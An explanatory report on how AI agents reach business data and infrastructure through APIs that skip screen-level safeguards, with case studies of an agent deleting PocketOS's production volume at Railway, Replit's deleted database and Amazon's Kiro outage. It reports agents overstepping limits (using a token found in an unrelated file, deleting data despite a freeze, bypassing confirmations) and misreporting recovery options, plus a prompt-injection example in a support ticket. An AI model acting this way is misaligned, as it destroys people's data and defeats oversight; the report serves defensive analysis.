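Steele has built a demonstration of the method, which relies on agents identifying themselves. Steele considers this reasonable because agents are generally not malicious and don't try to hide. The method would be less reliable if an agent removed the identifier, either by accident or because an attacker had manipulated the agent.

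At its annual conference in December 2026, AWS previewed a feature meant to give each agent a separate identity "with no more access than the person it's working for". *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), from the news site KBY Technologies, points out that this helps only if the permissions behind the identity are narrow. An agent with an administrator's permissions can do as much damage as an administrator, whichever identity it uses. Separate identities would still improve the log, because several agents would no longer have to share an identity.

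The new identities have short-lived credentials, some lasting an hour at most, according to the Chinese-language news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026). The preview has built-in support for three AWS services that companies use to run or connect agents. This support doesn't cover coding agents on engineers' laptops, which can most easily use a person's credentials.

### An agent that uses the screen

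AWS also sells Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents, which gives an agent a virtual desktop where it clicks and types in ordinary business software. The service has been generally available since June 2026. AWS presents it as a way to automate older programs without building an API for them. Its suggested uses include processing insurance claims and updating patient records.

In November AWS added a more detailed record of the agent's work, according to the Korean news report *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026). The agent signs in on behalf of a particular employee and gets that employee's permissions, but the record keeps the two identities separate. The service also captures the screen just before each action and turns the images into a video, with a summary written by an AI model.

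A claims manager who couldn't interpret a CloudTrail entry could watch this video and see which customer's form the agent had open. But watching takes time, and a manager who reads only the summary depends on a second model's account of what the first one did. Security and audit staff review the recording after the session, so it can help them find a mistake but not prevent it.

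## What the documentation shows: databases and business applications

The people who look after customer records, invoices and stock often can't read a script, unlike many of the engineers who manage most cloud platforms. These staff see their company's data through the forms of a business application, while an agent may use the application's API or connect directly to the database. Which safeguards still apply to the agent depends on whether the company built them into the forms, the API or the database.

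### Between the form and the database

A business application limits what its users can do. A form shows one record at a time and lets people edit only certain fields. Validation rules reject data that can't be right, such as a city that doesn't match the postcode. Row-level security controls which rows of a table each user can see or change, so that a salesperson in one region can't edit another region's customer records.

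Suppose a company has 8,000 customers, 1,600 in each of five regions. The application's code checks the postcode, and the database has a row-level rule that limits each region's account to its own customers. When an employee changes a city and presses Save, the application sends the database the first of these SQL commands. The second is the same command with the end missing:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET billing_city = 'San Francisco' WHERE id = 4182;

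UPDATE customers SET billing_city = 'San Francisco';
```

The WHERE clause limits the command to one customer. Without it, the command changes every customer record the account has permission to change. The form always adds the clause because it has one record open. An agent that writes its own SQL can leave the clause out, and the command is still valid.

| How the change arrives | One record at a time | Postcode check | Region rule | Customers changed if WHERE is missing |
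|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can't happen |
| Direct connection, regional account | No | No | Yes | 1,600 |
| Direct connection, administrator's account | No | No | No | 8,000 |

The region rule runs inside the database, so an agent with a direct connection can avoid it only by using an exempt account. PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, exempts superusers (administrators) and any account with a special bypass permission. It normally exempts a table's owner too, though the owner can choose to be subject to the rules.

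This weakness is older than agents. Oracle's *Managing Security for Application Developers* gives the example of someone who queries personnel data through SQL*Plus, a program for typing SQL commands, and so bypasses all the security measures in the human resources application. Oracle recommends enforcing security in the database as far as possible. Leaving out the WHERE clause is also a familiar human mistake. In *Using "Safe Updates" To Prevent Unbounded UPDATE And DELETE Statements In MySQL*, Nadel describes accidentally omitting it, changing every row in a table, and then learning that the MySQL database has a setting to prevent this. The sceptical engineer could cite both examples as evidence that agents face an old problem with known remedies.

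Agents make it easier to query a database directly instead of going through the application. *Oracle Deep Data Security Guide* (Sacheth, 2026) describes agents that use MCP to inspect a database's structure, identify the relevant data and write their own queries. Employees used to need some knowledge of SQL and the tables to bypass the application. Now an employee with neither can ask an agent a question and not realize that the agent queried the database directly to answer it.

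Some vendors have built the old remedies into their MCP servers. PlanetScale, which hosts databases, blocks any UPDATE or DELETE command without a WHERE clause, as well as TRUNCATE, which empties a table. This would stop the second command above, but not a command whose WHERE clause is too broad, such as one that selects every customer with an identifier above zero. For commands that change a table's structure or remove the table, the server prompts the language model to request confirmation from a person, a safeguard that works only if the model does so.

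Row-level security can mislead an agent. If the account has no access to any of a table's rows, a query returns nothing, or a count of zero, just as it would for an empty table. PlanetScale's server checks for this and adds a warning to the result. Without the warning, an agent looking for unused tables might list one that contains data.

### Whose name is in the log

Many commercial applications connect to their database through one powerful account, which Oracle calls the "One Big Application User". Employees sign in to the application, but the database doesn't identify them individually. Its log therefore can't be used to hold individuals accountable, and the application has to keep its own history of who changed what.

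An agent that connects directly with the application's account leaves a gap in both records. The database log might look like this, in a simplified form:

```text
14:02:11  crm_app  UPDATE customers SET billing_city = 'San Francisco' WHERE id = 4182
14:02:13  crm_app  UPDATE customers SET billing_city = 'San Francisco'
```

An employee made the first change on the form and an agent made the second, but both entries list only the shared account, "crm_app". The application's history would identify the employee but contain nothing about the agent, whose command bypassed the application. By comparing the two records, an investigator could work out that the second change came from outside the application, but not which agent made it or on whose instruction.

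Developers use shared accounts to make applications simpler to build. According to Oracle A-Team's *Building Secure AI Agents with Oracle AI Database 26ai Deep Data Security*, many AI applications also use shared accounts, often with broader permissions than the person asking the question has. An agent can then show an employee salaries they have no right to see.

Partial remedies exist. An application can pass the employee's identifier to an Oracle database with the connection, so that the log can include it. PlanetScale attaches a comment to every query from its MCP server, which distinguishes agents' queries from other traffic but doesn't name the person behind them. One of the SQL tools in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* runs each query with the permissions of the signed-in database user. That user can be a person or a service account, and the original problem returns if several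 agents share a service account.

Oracle's newer product, Deep Data Security, goes further. With each request, the application sends the database proof of both the user's identity and its own, and the database applies limits to both. An agent can therefore have less access than the person it works for, as with the labels AWS attaches to agents' requests. Oracle's *Deep Data Security* also promises audit records that name the actual user or agent. However, Sacheth notes that these detailed permissions cover only application users. Database administrators and table owners remain under Oracle's older controls, so the product wouldn't restrain an agent that signs in with an administrator's account.

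### Supabase's advice on live data

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases, mainly for developers of web and mobile applications. Its MCP server has a tool, "execute_sql", that runs whatever SQL the agent writes. Other tools change the structure of tables, deploy code or pause a whole project. The server works with the developer's permissions. Supabase designed it only for development and testing, and tells customers never to connect it to production data, the live records that a business depends on.

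For customers who connect real data anyway, Supabase recommends a read-only mode. The server then runs every query as a database user that can't write, and Supabase disables 11 other tools that make changes. A second setting limits the agent to one project. Supabase's setup page can add both settings to the server's web address, but a developer who uses the address without them gives the agent write access to every project in the organisation.

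The credential may not provide a second safeguard. Some customers have to register their own connection to the server, and Supabase currently requires them to grant write access to every available scope, though it plans to offer narrower ones. These customers can still choose read-only mode, but the limit then comes from a setting in the web address, not the credential.

The server's record of changes also depends on which tool the model chooses. When an agent changes a table's structure with "apply_migration", the database tracks the change. Supabase advises models to use "execute_sql" only for queries that don't change the structure, but a model might not follow that advice. A developer reviewing the tracked changes could therefore miss one that the agent made with "execute_sql".

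Read-only mode prevents an agent from damaging data but not from disclosing it. Supabase considers prompt injection the bigger danger, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. In its example, a customer submits a support ticket telling the agent to copy a confidential table into the reply. An employee who opened the ticket on screen would probably ignore the strange message. If the employee asks an agent to show the ticket, the agent may carry out the instruction with the employee's permissions.

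Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responded to a demonstration of this attack by a team called General Analysis. Supabase objected that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, which it described as "fully enforced", but acknowledged that an MCP server may operate with higher privileges, as the one in the demonstration did. The acknowledgment matters more to a customer than the objection because PostgreSQL exempts sufficiently privileged accounts from row-level security. Supabase added that, as of September 2025, nobody had reported a customer losing data this way.

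Supabase tells developers to keep approval prompts switched on and to read the details of each call. It expects them to tire of this and warns that an attacker may push the harmful part of a call out of view in the prompt. JetBrains' *AI Tools* describes a setting in the company's programming software that lets agents modify data in every connected database without confirmation.

The advice to stay away from production data is sound, but Supabase concedes that many customers won't follow it. People who build applications mainly by instructing an AI model often have no security team and no separate test database, so they develop on the live database. Supabase gives no figures for this. It offers these customers database copies for an agent to work in, but only on a paid plan.

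In *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?*, Agarwal, Amini and colleagues at IBM (2025) argue for data systems that agents design, run and repair, but they still want a person to approve any action that changes the system's state. They point out that a change to data or table structure can affect other processes that depend on it, and they leave the removal of human checks to future research.

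### Salesforce without the screen

Most employees never use a database directly, and a company may prefer that its agents don't either. In April 2026, Salesforce announced Headless 360, which gives agents access to its business applications without using the screens. It includes more than 60 MCP tools, 4,000 APIs and 220 typed commands. The APIs already existed, and programmers have long used them to build websites and mobile apps on Salesforce, but now an agent can choose among them as it works.

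Many Salesforce customers have relied on a mix of limits in the screen and rules attached to the data. In *What Salesforce Headless 360 Means For Developers*, Winkelmeyer (2026), who leads Salesforce's developer advocacy team, writes that this mix isn't enough once the screen is no longer the main way in, and that customers need to enforce all of their rules at the level of the data. They can do this with validation rules, Salesforce's settings for who can see which records, or code.

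Winkelmeyer also claims that Salesforce applies the same protections to every API call, MCP tool and command:

- The agent acts as a specific user, with that user's access to records and fields.
- It can use only the tools and actions that the customer has exposed.
- Validation rules, approval chains and automatic actions all run, whichever route the agent takes.

This is a vendor's description of its own design, without test results. It is also compatible with the warning, because Salesforce can only enforce an approval chain that a customer has set up. If the sales director has always approved large refunds by email, Salesforce has no approval chain to apply to them.

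### One rule in two places

The following example uses an invented company. Its salespeople can give discounts of up to 20%, and have to write down a reason for anything higher. The company could put this rule in the page, so that the form insists on a reason whenever someone types a larger number. Or it could put it in the data layer with a Salesforce validation rule:

```text
AND(Discount__c > 0.20, ISBLANK(Discount_Reason__c))
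```

Salesforce does not save a record if this formula is true, which happens when the discount is above 20% and the reason is blank. The table shows what happens when someone tries to record a 35% discount.

| Who records the discount | Rule only in the page | Rule in the data layer |
|---|---|---|
| An employee, on the form, without a reason | Refused | Refused |
| An agent, through the API, without a reason | Saved | Refused |
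| An agent, through the API, with an invented reason | Saved | Saved |

The second row shows the gap that Winkelmeyer warns about. The third shows a limit of the data-layer rule, which checks that a reason was entered but not that it is true. After an error message, an agent might enter a plausible sentence and try again. An employee could also make something up, but would know that the reason was false and that a manager might ask about it. If the company wants someone to consider each large discount, it needs an approval step.

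Moving rules out of the page can take some work. In ServiceNow, a UI policy (a browser rule) and a data policy (which covers other routes) can each require closing notes on a technical problem. ServiceNow's *Convert a UI policy to a data policy* describes a built-in way to turn one into the other. The conversion isn't available for UI policies that run scripts, so customers have to rebuild some of their more elaborate rules by hand.

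ServiceNow also lets customers exempt some routes from a data policy, including bulk imports and an older type of web service. An administrator who sees that a data policy exists still has to check which exemptions are on. Unlike UI policies, data policies can't hide fields on a form, so ServiceNow suggests that customers may want to use both.

### An agent that fills in the forms

Microsoft takes a different approach in Dynamics 365 finance and operations, which companies use for accounting, purchasing and stock. Its MCP server includes "form tools" that let an agent open a form, fill in fields, press buttons and save. Microsoft says the agent works with the application's data and business logic as a person with the same security access would.

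The agent reads a structured description of the form instead of looking at a screen. The MCP server sends it the same description that the application normally sends to a user's browser, with the fields, data and buttons that the user's role permits. If a purchasing clerk's role doesn't include the button for approving a payment, the agent doesn't receive that button, and the server rejects any attempt to use it. Rules that the application enforces when someone presses a button therefore also apply to the agent.

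The agent has less power than people in one respect. Even when it has the administrator's role, Microsoft blocks it from a list of administrative forms that an administrator can use on screen. The list includes the forms for assigning roles, managing users and configuring the separation of duties (rules that stop one person from, say, both creating a supplier and paying it).

This is only a partial counterexample, because the server has other tools too. Its "data tools" create, update and delete records directly. Microsoft recommends them for these routine changes because they are faster and need fewer calls, and it suggests that developers instruct their agents to prefer them. It compares the agent to a person at the screen only when describing the form tools. According to ERP Today's *Microsoft Gives AI Agents a Governed Path into Dynamics 365 ERP*, the data tools have been on by default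 since version 10.0.47, the earliest version that supports the server. "Action tools" can run business logic that isn't on any form, but only where a developer has written the code for it and set its permissions. A customer who wants agents to work through the same forms as employees therefore has to check which tools the agents use.

Form tools don't necessarily make review easier either. An older version of the server had 13 tools for specific business functions. Microsoft has replaced such narrow tools, including one called "Release Purchase Requisition Lines", with general ones such as "form_click_control". A purchasing manager could understand a request to use the old tool, but would learn little from a request to click a control unless the prompt also named the form, the button and the order. The agent also works without opening the application's window, so a colleague can't glance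 at a screen to see what it is doing.

### Controls that depend on people being slow

OSF Digital's *What Happens to Governance When AI Agents Bypass the Interface* describes several unwritten safeguards that companies get from their screens and working habits without planning to. A form may not show the Approve button until someone has opened the review. A clerk handles one record at a time and may pause over a strange request. Changes happen during office hours, when someone is around to notice a problem. An experienced colleague takes a second look at certain cases, though no policy requires it.

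OSF Digital, a consultancy that sells help with such problems, presents no cases or measurements. Its claim that agents "cannot navigate screens" is also wrong, since Amazon offers virtual desktops for agents. Its list is still useful because companies can check each item against their own procedures.

Permissions don't replace these controls. They determine which records an agent can change, but usually not how many, in what order or at what time of day. Suppose a clerk misreads an instruction and gives suppliers the wrong payment terms, at a rate of one every three minutes. If a colleague notices after three hours, 60 suppliers have the wrong terms. An agent with the same permissions and the same misunderstanding, making two changes a second, could have changed 21,600 in that time.

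OSF Digital estimates that even mature companies have automated only 30% to 40% of a typical important process. It doesn't say how it got this figure, but its argument doesn't depend on the exact number. To automate a task with conventional software, a company has to write down the rules, because a programmer needs them. The remaining work, which companies now want agents to do, depends partly on experience and habit.

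A human check may also be lost when work passes between systems. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company whose agents passed sales deals from one system to the next. One agent created the quotes, another recorded the revenue, a third bought outside services to fulfil the contracts and a fourth updated commissions. Each had permission for its own step. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the profit on the deal.

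Acciarri and Sullivan, who work for the consultancy PwC, give no details that would let anyone verify the story, and it may be a composite or invented. It is most useful as a question for other companies to ask. When employees passed deals along by hand, someone in finance might have noticed that a contract was losing money, even if checking wasn't formally part of the job.

Companies can turn some of these habits into explicit limits. OSF Digital recommends setting them one process at a time, specifying the order of the steps, how many records one action can affect, when the agent can run and which cases need a person. Oracle already advises database customers to set similar limits. If a script runs for an hour from eight o'clock each evening, its account should be able to sign in only during that hour. An agent that updates supplier accounts could similarly be limited to weekday mornings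 and 50 changes per batch.

The colleague's second look is harder to replace. An accounts clerk might hesitate if a supplier changed its bank details twice in a week, or if the request arrived just before a holiday. A company can require approval in those cases once it knows about them, but the clerk may never have thought of them as rules.

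## A documented case: the deleted database at Railway

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept the database at Railway, which hosts applications and databases for developers. PocketOS's founder and Railway both published accounts and blame different things, but they agree on how the agent deleted the data and that nothing in the API delayed the deletion.

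On Railway, a database keeps its files on a volume, a unit of storage similar to a disk. Users can divide a project into environments. PocketOS had a production environment for its customers and a staging environment for testing changes before they reached production.

### One request on a Friday afternoon

The founder, Jer Crane, wrote about the deletion on Saturday 25 April, the day after it happened. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* identifies the agent as Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging. According to Crane:

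1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume.
3. It searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send one request to Railway's API, which deleted the production volume. This took nine seconds.

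The core of the request was a single line, in which "mutation" is the API's term for a command that changes something:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Like the Salesforce command that changes a customer's city, the line identifies its target only by a string of characters. It contains no reference to PocketOS, a database or production.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. A model's later explanation isn't a reliable account of why it acted, and neither Crane nor Railway confirms this one. But the mistake is plausible, because Railway's command-line tool (version 4.42.1) sends both the volume's identifier and the environment when someone detaches a volume, but only the identifier when someone deletes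 one.

The agent had written rules from Cursor and PocketOS. One rule that it quoted to Crane forbids destructive commands in Git, a version control system, unless the user asks for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that limits have to be built into the API and the credentials.

### The dashboard waited 48 hours

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Until that week, he writes, the API destroyed a volume as soon as it received the command, and customers couldn't get it back. When they deleted a volume in the dashboard, they had 48 hours to cancel.

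An earlier post, Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how deletion worked when a customer used the dashboard. The deletion began as a staged change, which the customer could discard. When the customer applied it, Railway checked that they were an administrator and asked for a second sign-in code if they had set one up. It then emailed the project's administrators and waited 48 hours before destroying the data, to allow time for someone to cancel.

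The code in that post suggests why the API behaved differently. The function that deletes a volume starts the waiting period only if it receives a request for a delay, the user's identity and the number of a staged change. If any of these is missing, it deletes the volume immediately. A direct call to `volumeDelete` involves no staged change.

According to Railway's *Public API*, though, the dashboard runs on the same API that the company offers to the public. The delay came from the particular commands the dashboard sent, which a program could in principle have sent too. In summer 2026 Railway's support bot explained one way to do this in aharrell's *Fried-Rice*, a thread on the company's support forum. A program stages the removal of a volume with one command and applies it with another.

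The command-line tool had some of the dashboard's safeguards. It asked for confirmation and, if the account used one, a sign-in code before sending the same `volumeDelete` command. An agent that called the API directly skipped those checks.

| How someone deleted a volume before the repair | Confirmation | Sign-in code | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Yes | If set up | 48 hours |
| Command-line tool (version 4.42.1) | Yes, unless told to skip it | If set up | None |
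| Direct call to `volumeDelete` | No | No | None |

Abdelwahab presents the API's behaviour as a convention that other software relied on. A deployment script authenticates, sends a command and is written on the assumption that the command will run. A confirmation step would have stopped scripts that run at night with nobody there to confirm.

### An earlier loss through the same gap

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a production volume through the same command. antjanlaban (2026) doesn't mention an agent in *Postgress volume lost*. Two volumes were attached at the same location, which prevented the database from starting. The customer used `volumeDelete` to remove one of them at about 20:40 UTC on 13 April, but deleted the wrong one.

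A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, and the API "bypasses this safeguard". The forum doesn't show the reply's exact date, but the posts' listed ages suggest mid-April. The thread ends with no sign that the customer got the data back.

At least one Railway employee could therefore describe the gap precisely before the agent reached it, and quoted a warning about permanent deletion from Railway's API documentation. Not everyone at the company seems to have known. Crane says that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded to news of the PocketOS deletion with "That 1000% shouldn't be possible."

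Conventional software had caused a similar loss. In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, davidmreed describes an accident from about February 2026 with Terraform, a program that sets up servers from configuration files. Terraform deleted and recreated a service instead of importing it, and the service lost its volume.

Both accidents arguably show a fault in Railway's design that had nothing to do with AI, but the deletions began differently. The customer on 13 April meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion.

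### A token for domains that could delete volumes

Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete production volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it. Abdelwahab confirms that the token covered the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers, and concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

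They disagree about the alternatives. Crane claims that Railway doesn't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, so that every token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, which Railway's documentation also describes:

- An account token covers everything the user can reach, in every workspace (a team's shared area).
- A workspace token covers one workspace.
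- A project token covers one environment within one project.
- Outside applications can use OAuth, in which the user approves particular permissions.

Crane was wrong about environments but largely right about operations. The first three kinds of token limit where a program can act but not what it can do there, so PocketOS couldn't have created one limited to managing domains. In August 2026, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to protect a production system from agents, and learned that Railway had none.

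A project token might not have worked for the domains either. PocketOS managed them with the command-line tool. According to andreahlert, a customer who answered a question in *Railway CLI rejects newly created tokens for non-interactive CI auth*, project tokens in that tool support only commands such as deploying an application or reading its logs. PocketOS may have been able to restrict its token indirectly. A reply in mariocodesforfun's *API Token Read Only Access* says that a token should inherit its creator's permissions, so a customer could invite an extra user with a limited role and create the token from that account.

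PocketOS tested changes outside production, as engineers usually recommend. This precaution failed because the token was account-wide, so an agent working in staging could also use it on production.

### Missing backups and recovered data

The backups seemed to disappear with the volume. Crane cites a line in Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concludes that Railway had stored the backups on the volume they were supposed to protect. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Another customer, tlonny, had raised this danger well before the incident in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes and worried about one day wiping production by accident and losing the backups too.

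Abdelwahab instead says that the API command also deleted the volume's backups from Railway's records, which made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. That Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

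Railway did recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane says Railway's chief executive had just sent the news. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Crane's describes Saturday and Railway's the following week. PocketOS got its data back after roughly three days, but its customers had already done a weekend of emergency work.

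Other customers couldn't count on the same result. On 13 April, antjanlaban had asked whether Railway had a copy in its own infrastructure and was told the deletion was permanent. Staff also told davidmreed that Railway couldn't recover volumes that users had deleted themselves. Abdelwahab doesn't explain why PocketOS's data was recoverable when theirs apparently wasn't, or which copy Railway used.

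### What Railway changed

Railway repaired the command within days. In *Changelog #0288*, dated 1 May, Railway announced that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Abdelwahab's post had already described the change as complete. Railway also delayed deletion of the backups and promised to reconsider how it presents the different tokens. On 15 May, Railway announced point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL, which lets a customer restore a database to its state at a chosen moment.

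The repair may not cover every way to lose a volume's contents. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a production volume on 7 May. The reply said that the 48-hour period applies to deleted volumes, but suggested that it doesn't apply to wiped ones. Railway's *Backups* lists the line that Crane quoted among the feature's known limitations. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* was also out of date after the repair, and in August still described `volumeDelete` as permanent.

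Railway prefers agents to use the routes it has built for them. On the day of the deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0287* (2026) announced that the company's own agent, which prepares destructive operations as staged changes, was available to every customer. In May, danniel-porto (2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that the agent had erased a database. The support bot pointed out that the user's screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so Railway had never applied them.

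Railway also has an MCP server, which lets the user choose the workspaces and projects an agent can reach. Abdelwahab writes that because the server has a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." This claim is too strong, because an agent connected to the server could still contact the API directly if it found a token in a file, as the PocketOS agent did.

### Which safeguards would have helped

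Some safeguards would have stopped the agent from deleting the volume. Others would only have let PocketOS restore the data without waiting for Railway.

| Safeguard | Would the agent have deleted the volume? | Could PocketOS have restored the data itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Token for domains only | No | Not needed |
| Token for staging only | No | Not needed |
| Token for production only | Possibly | No recent data |
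| Confirmation the agent can give | Probably | No recent data |
| Confirmation only a person can give | Only if the person agreed | No recent data, if the person agreed |
| Soft delete in the API | Yes | Yes, for 48 hours |
| Separate daily backup | Yes | Yes, except for the last day or less |

The third row matters because a company's web domains usually lead to its production system. Even the narrowest token that could do PocketOS's job might therefore have covered the volume the agent deleted. Restricting where a token can act helps only if the dangerous action is in a different place from the useful work.

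A confirmation would have helped only if the agent couldn't supply it. When a program runs Railway's command-line tool with nobody at the keyboard, the tool won't delete a volume and returns an error that ends "Use --yes to skip confirmation." An agent can add that flag and try again. A sign-in code from an employee's phone would have been harder to get past, and Crane calls for approval by text message or email. The message would also have to show what the volume contained, because an employee who knew the agent was working in staging might well have approved the deletion of a volume identified only as "3d2c42fb".

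With a soft delete, PocketOS would still have had an outage until someone restored the volume, but there would have been plenty of time to restore it, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Administrators also have to know how to restore a volume. In July 2026, a customer who had deleted a development database tried to reattach its volume with the command-line tool, according to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026). The tool reported success, but the files remained inaccessible and the customer lost the data. Railway's support bot explained afterwards that the customer should have used a link emailed to the administrators. The delay before permanent deletion can also interfere with ordinary work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on Railway's free plan couldn't deploy a new service because the deleted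 volume still counted towards the plan's storage.

Separate backups can be restored even if nobody notices a deletion within two days. Railway's PostgreSQL guide describes "logical dumps", copies of a database's contents that the customer controls. A nightly dump would have reduced the gap in PocketOS's records from three months to a day at most. But the agent's token gave it access to every workspace in the account, so PocketOS would have needed to keep the copy outside Railway, or at least under a different account.

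### Volumes missing from the dashboard

An administrator can cancel a deletion only if they know about it, and in 2026 several customers reported volumes that the dashboard didn't show. One of them, meirelon, wrote in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that they had moved a database to another region and deleted the old service in August, but the service's volume remained. The dashboard shows each volume on the card of the service it belongs to, so it didn't show a volume without a service. The command-line tool and the API still listed it.

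meirelon tried to delete the volume in several ways. The command-line tool and the API reported success, but the volume stayed on their lists. Railway's support bot replied that the deletion had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. meirelon then withdrew the main complaint but maintained that the dashboard offered no way to see or cancel the pending deletion. The only notice was the email.

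A few days later, alfer-svg (2026) described the same missing volume in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* and got much the same answer. In about March, before the PocketOS deletion, mre-scrum-master had reported a missing volume in *Phantom volume visible in CLI but not in dashboard* and received no reply in the thread.

These reports come from individual users, who can misread their own systems. In *Volume ID*, chloedaly (2026) complained that summer of a stuck volume that the dashboard didn't show, but staff found that it had finished deleting and that a healthy volume had replaced it. But three customers independently described a volume that had no service and didn't appear in the dashboard. The bot replied to two of them, explaining the delay without disputing that description. Railway's dashboard probably did omit such volumes, though the reports don't show how many customers this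 affected. The harm to meirelon was minor, about two cents a month in storage. It could be greater if an agent deleted a volume that someone still needed and the administrators overlooked the email.

### How much one case can prove

The PocketOS case is unusually good evidence about Railway's two interfaces. Crane had lost data and consulted a lawyer, so he had a reason to blame Railway, but Railway had no reason to invent a weakness in its own API. The employee's reply about the 13 April deletion confirms the weakness independently of both. Together, these sources establish that a person who deleted data in the dashboard had two days to reverse it, while an agent could delete the same data permanently with one API request.

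The available evidence reveals much less about the agent. Crane quotes its explanation but doesn't publish the full record of its session, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Another model, or the same model on another day, might have asked before deleting anything. Nobody has reported how many agents used Railway's API that month without causing damage.

Summaries can distort even a well-documented case. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists a "30-hour outage" and "significant data loss". The 30 hours were how long Crane had waited to learn whether recovery was possible, and the entry doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data.

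## Other case reports, and what collections of incidents show

At Railway, the dashboard provided a 48-hour delay that the agent's route to the data lacked. Other published accidents rarely show such a clear difference between the two interfaces. In most of them, the agent could do about as much as the person using it, and nobody had to approve the harmful step.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, a service where people create software by describing it to an agent. He had told the agent to freeze all changes, but it deleted the application's live database, including records of about 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one and got the data back.

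Review failed because the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the software didn't enforce it. Correction worked, but a user might never have tried it if they had believed the agent. Replit also gives its users a command line, so a skilled user could probably do anything to the database that the agent could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

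### Amazon's Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a live system in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. It affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

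The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

In its statement, Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual action, and that no customer asked about the interruption. Amazon also told reporters that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

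The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving a length, and its statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Both accounts describe permissions that were too broad. They differ over whether it matters that an agent chose the action. Gizmodo responds to Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but an agent made this one. That describes the event fairly, but it doesn't show that an engineer with the same permissions would have chosen better.

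Amazon's phrase "user error" is harder to defend. After the outage, the company made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. If AWS hadn't previously required a second approval, the engineer broke no rule by going without one, and the fault lay partly in the company's process. The Stack points out that AWS didn't specify who counts as a "peer", so it isn't clear how independent the new check is.

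The Financial Times also described a second disruption, involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said that this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", and it told The Decoder about safeguards introduced after "these events", in the plural. Amazon later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements could all be true if the incident affected only an internal system, but someone who read only the later one would probably conclude that nothing had happened.

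Outsiders can't settle these points because AWS never released its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon also had a commercial reason to play down Kiro's part. Its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The newspaper's anonymous sources may have had a grievance, since some Amazon engineers reportedly preferred competing products.

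Review clearly failed, and correction was slow if the reported 13 hours is right. The agent's permissions were no greater than the engineer's, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether an engineer with the same role would have needed a second approval to delete the environment by hand. If so, the agent's route skipped a check that applied to people; otherwise, Amazon is right to call this an access control problem.

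### A comparison command that emptied a database

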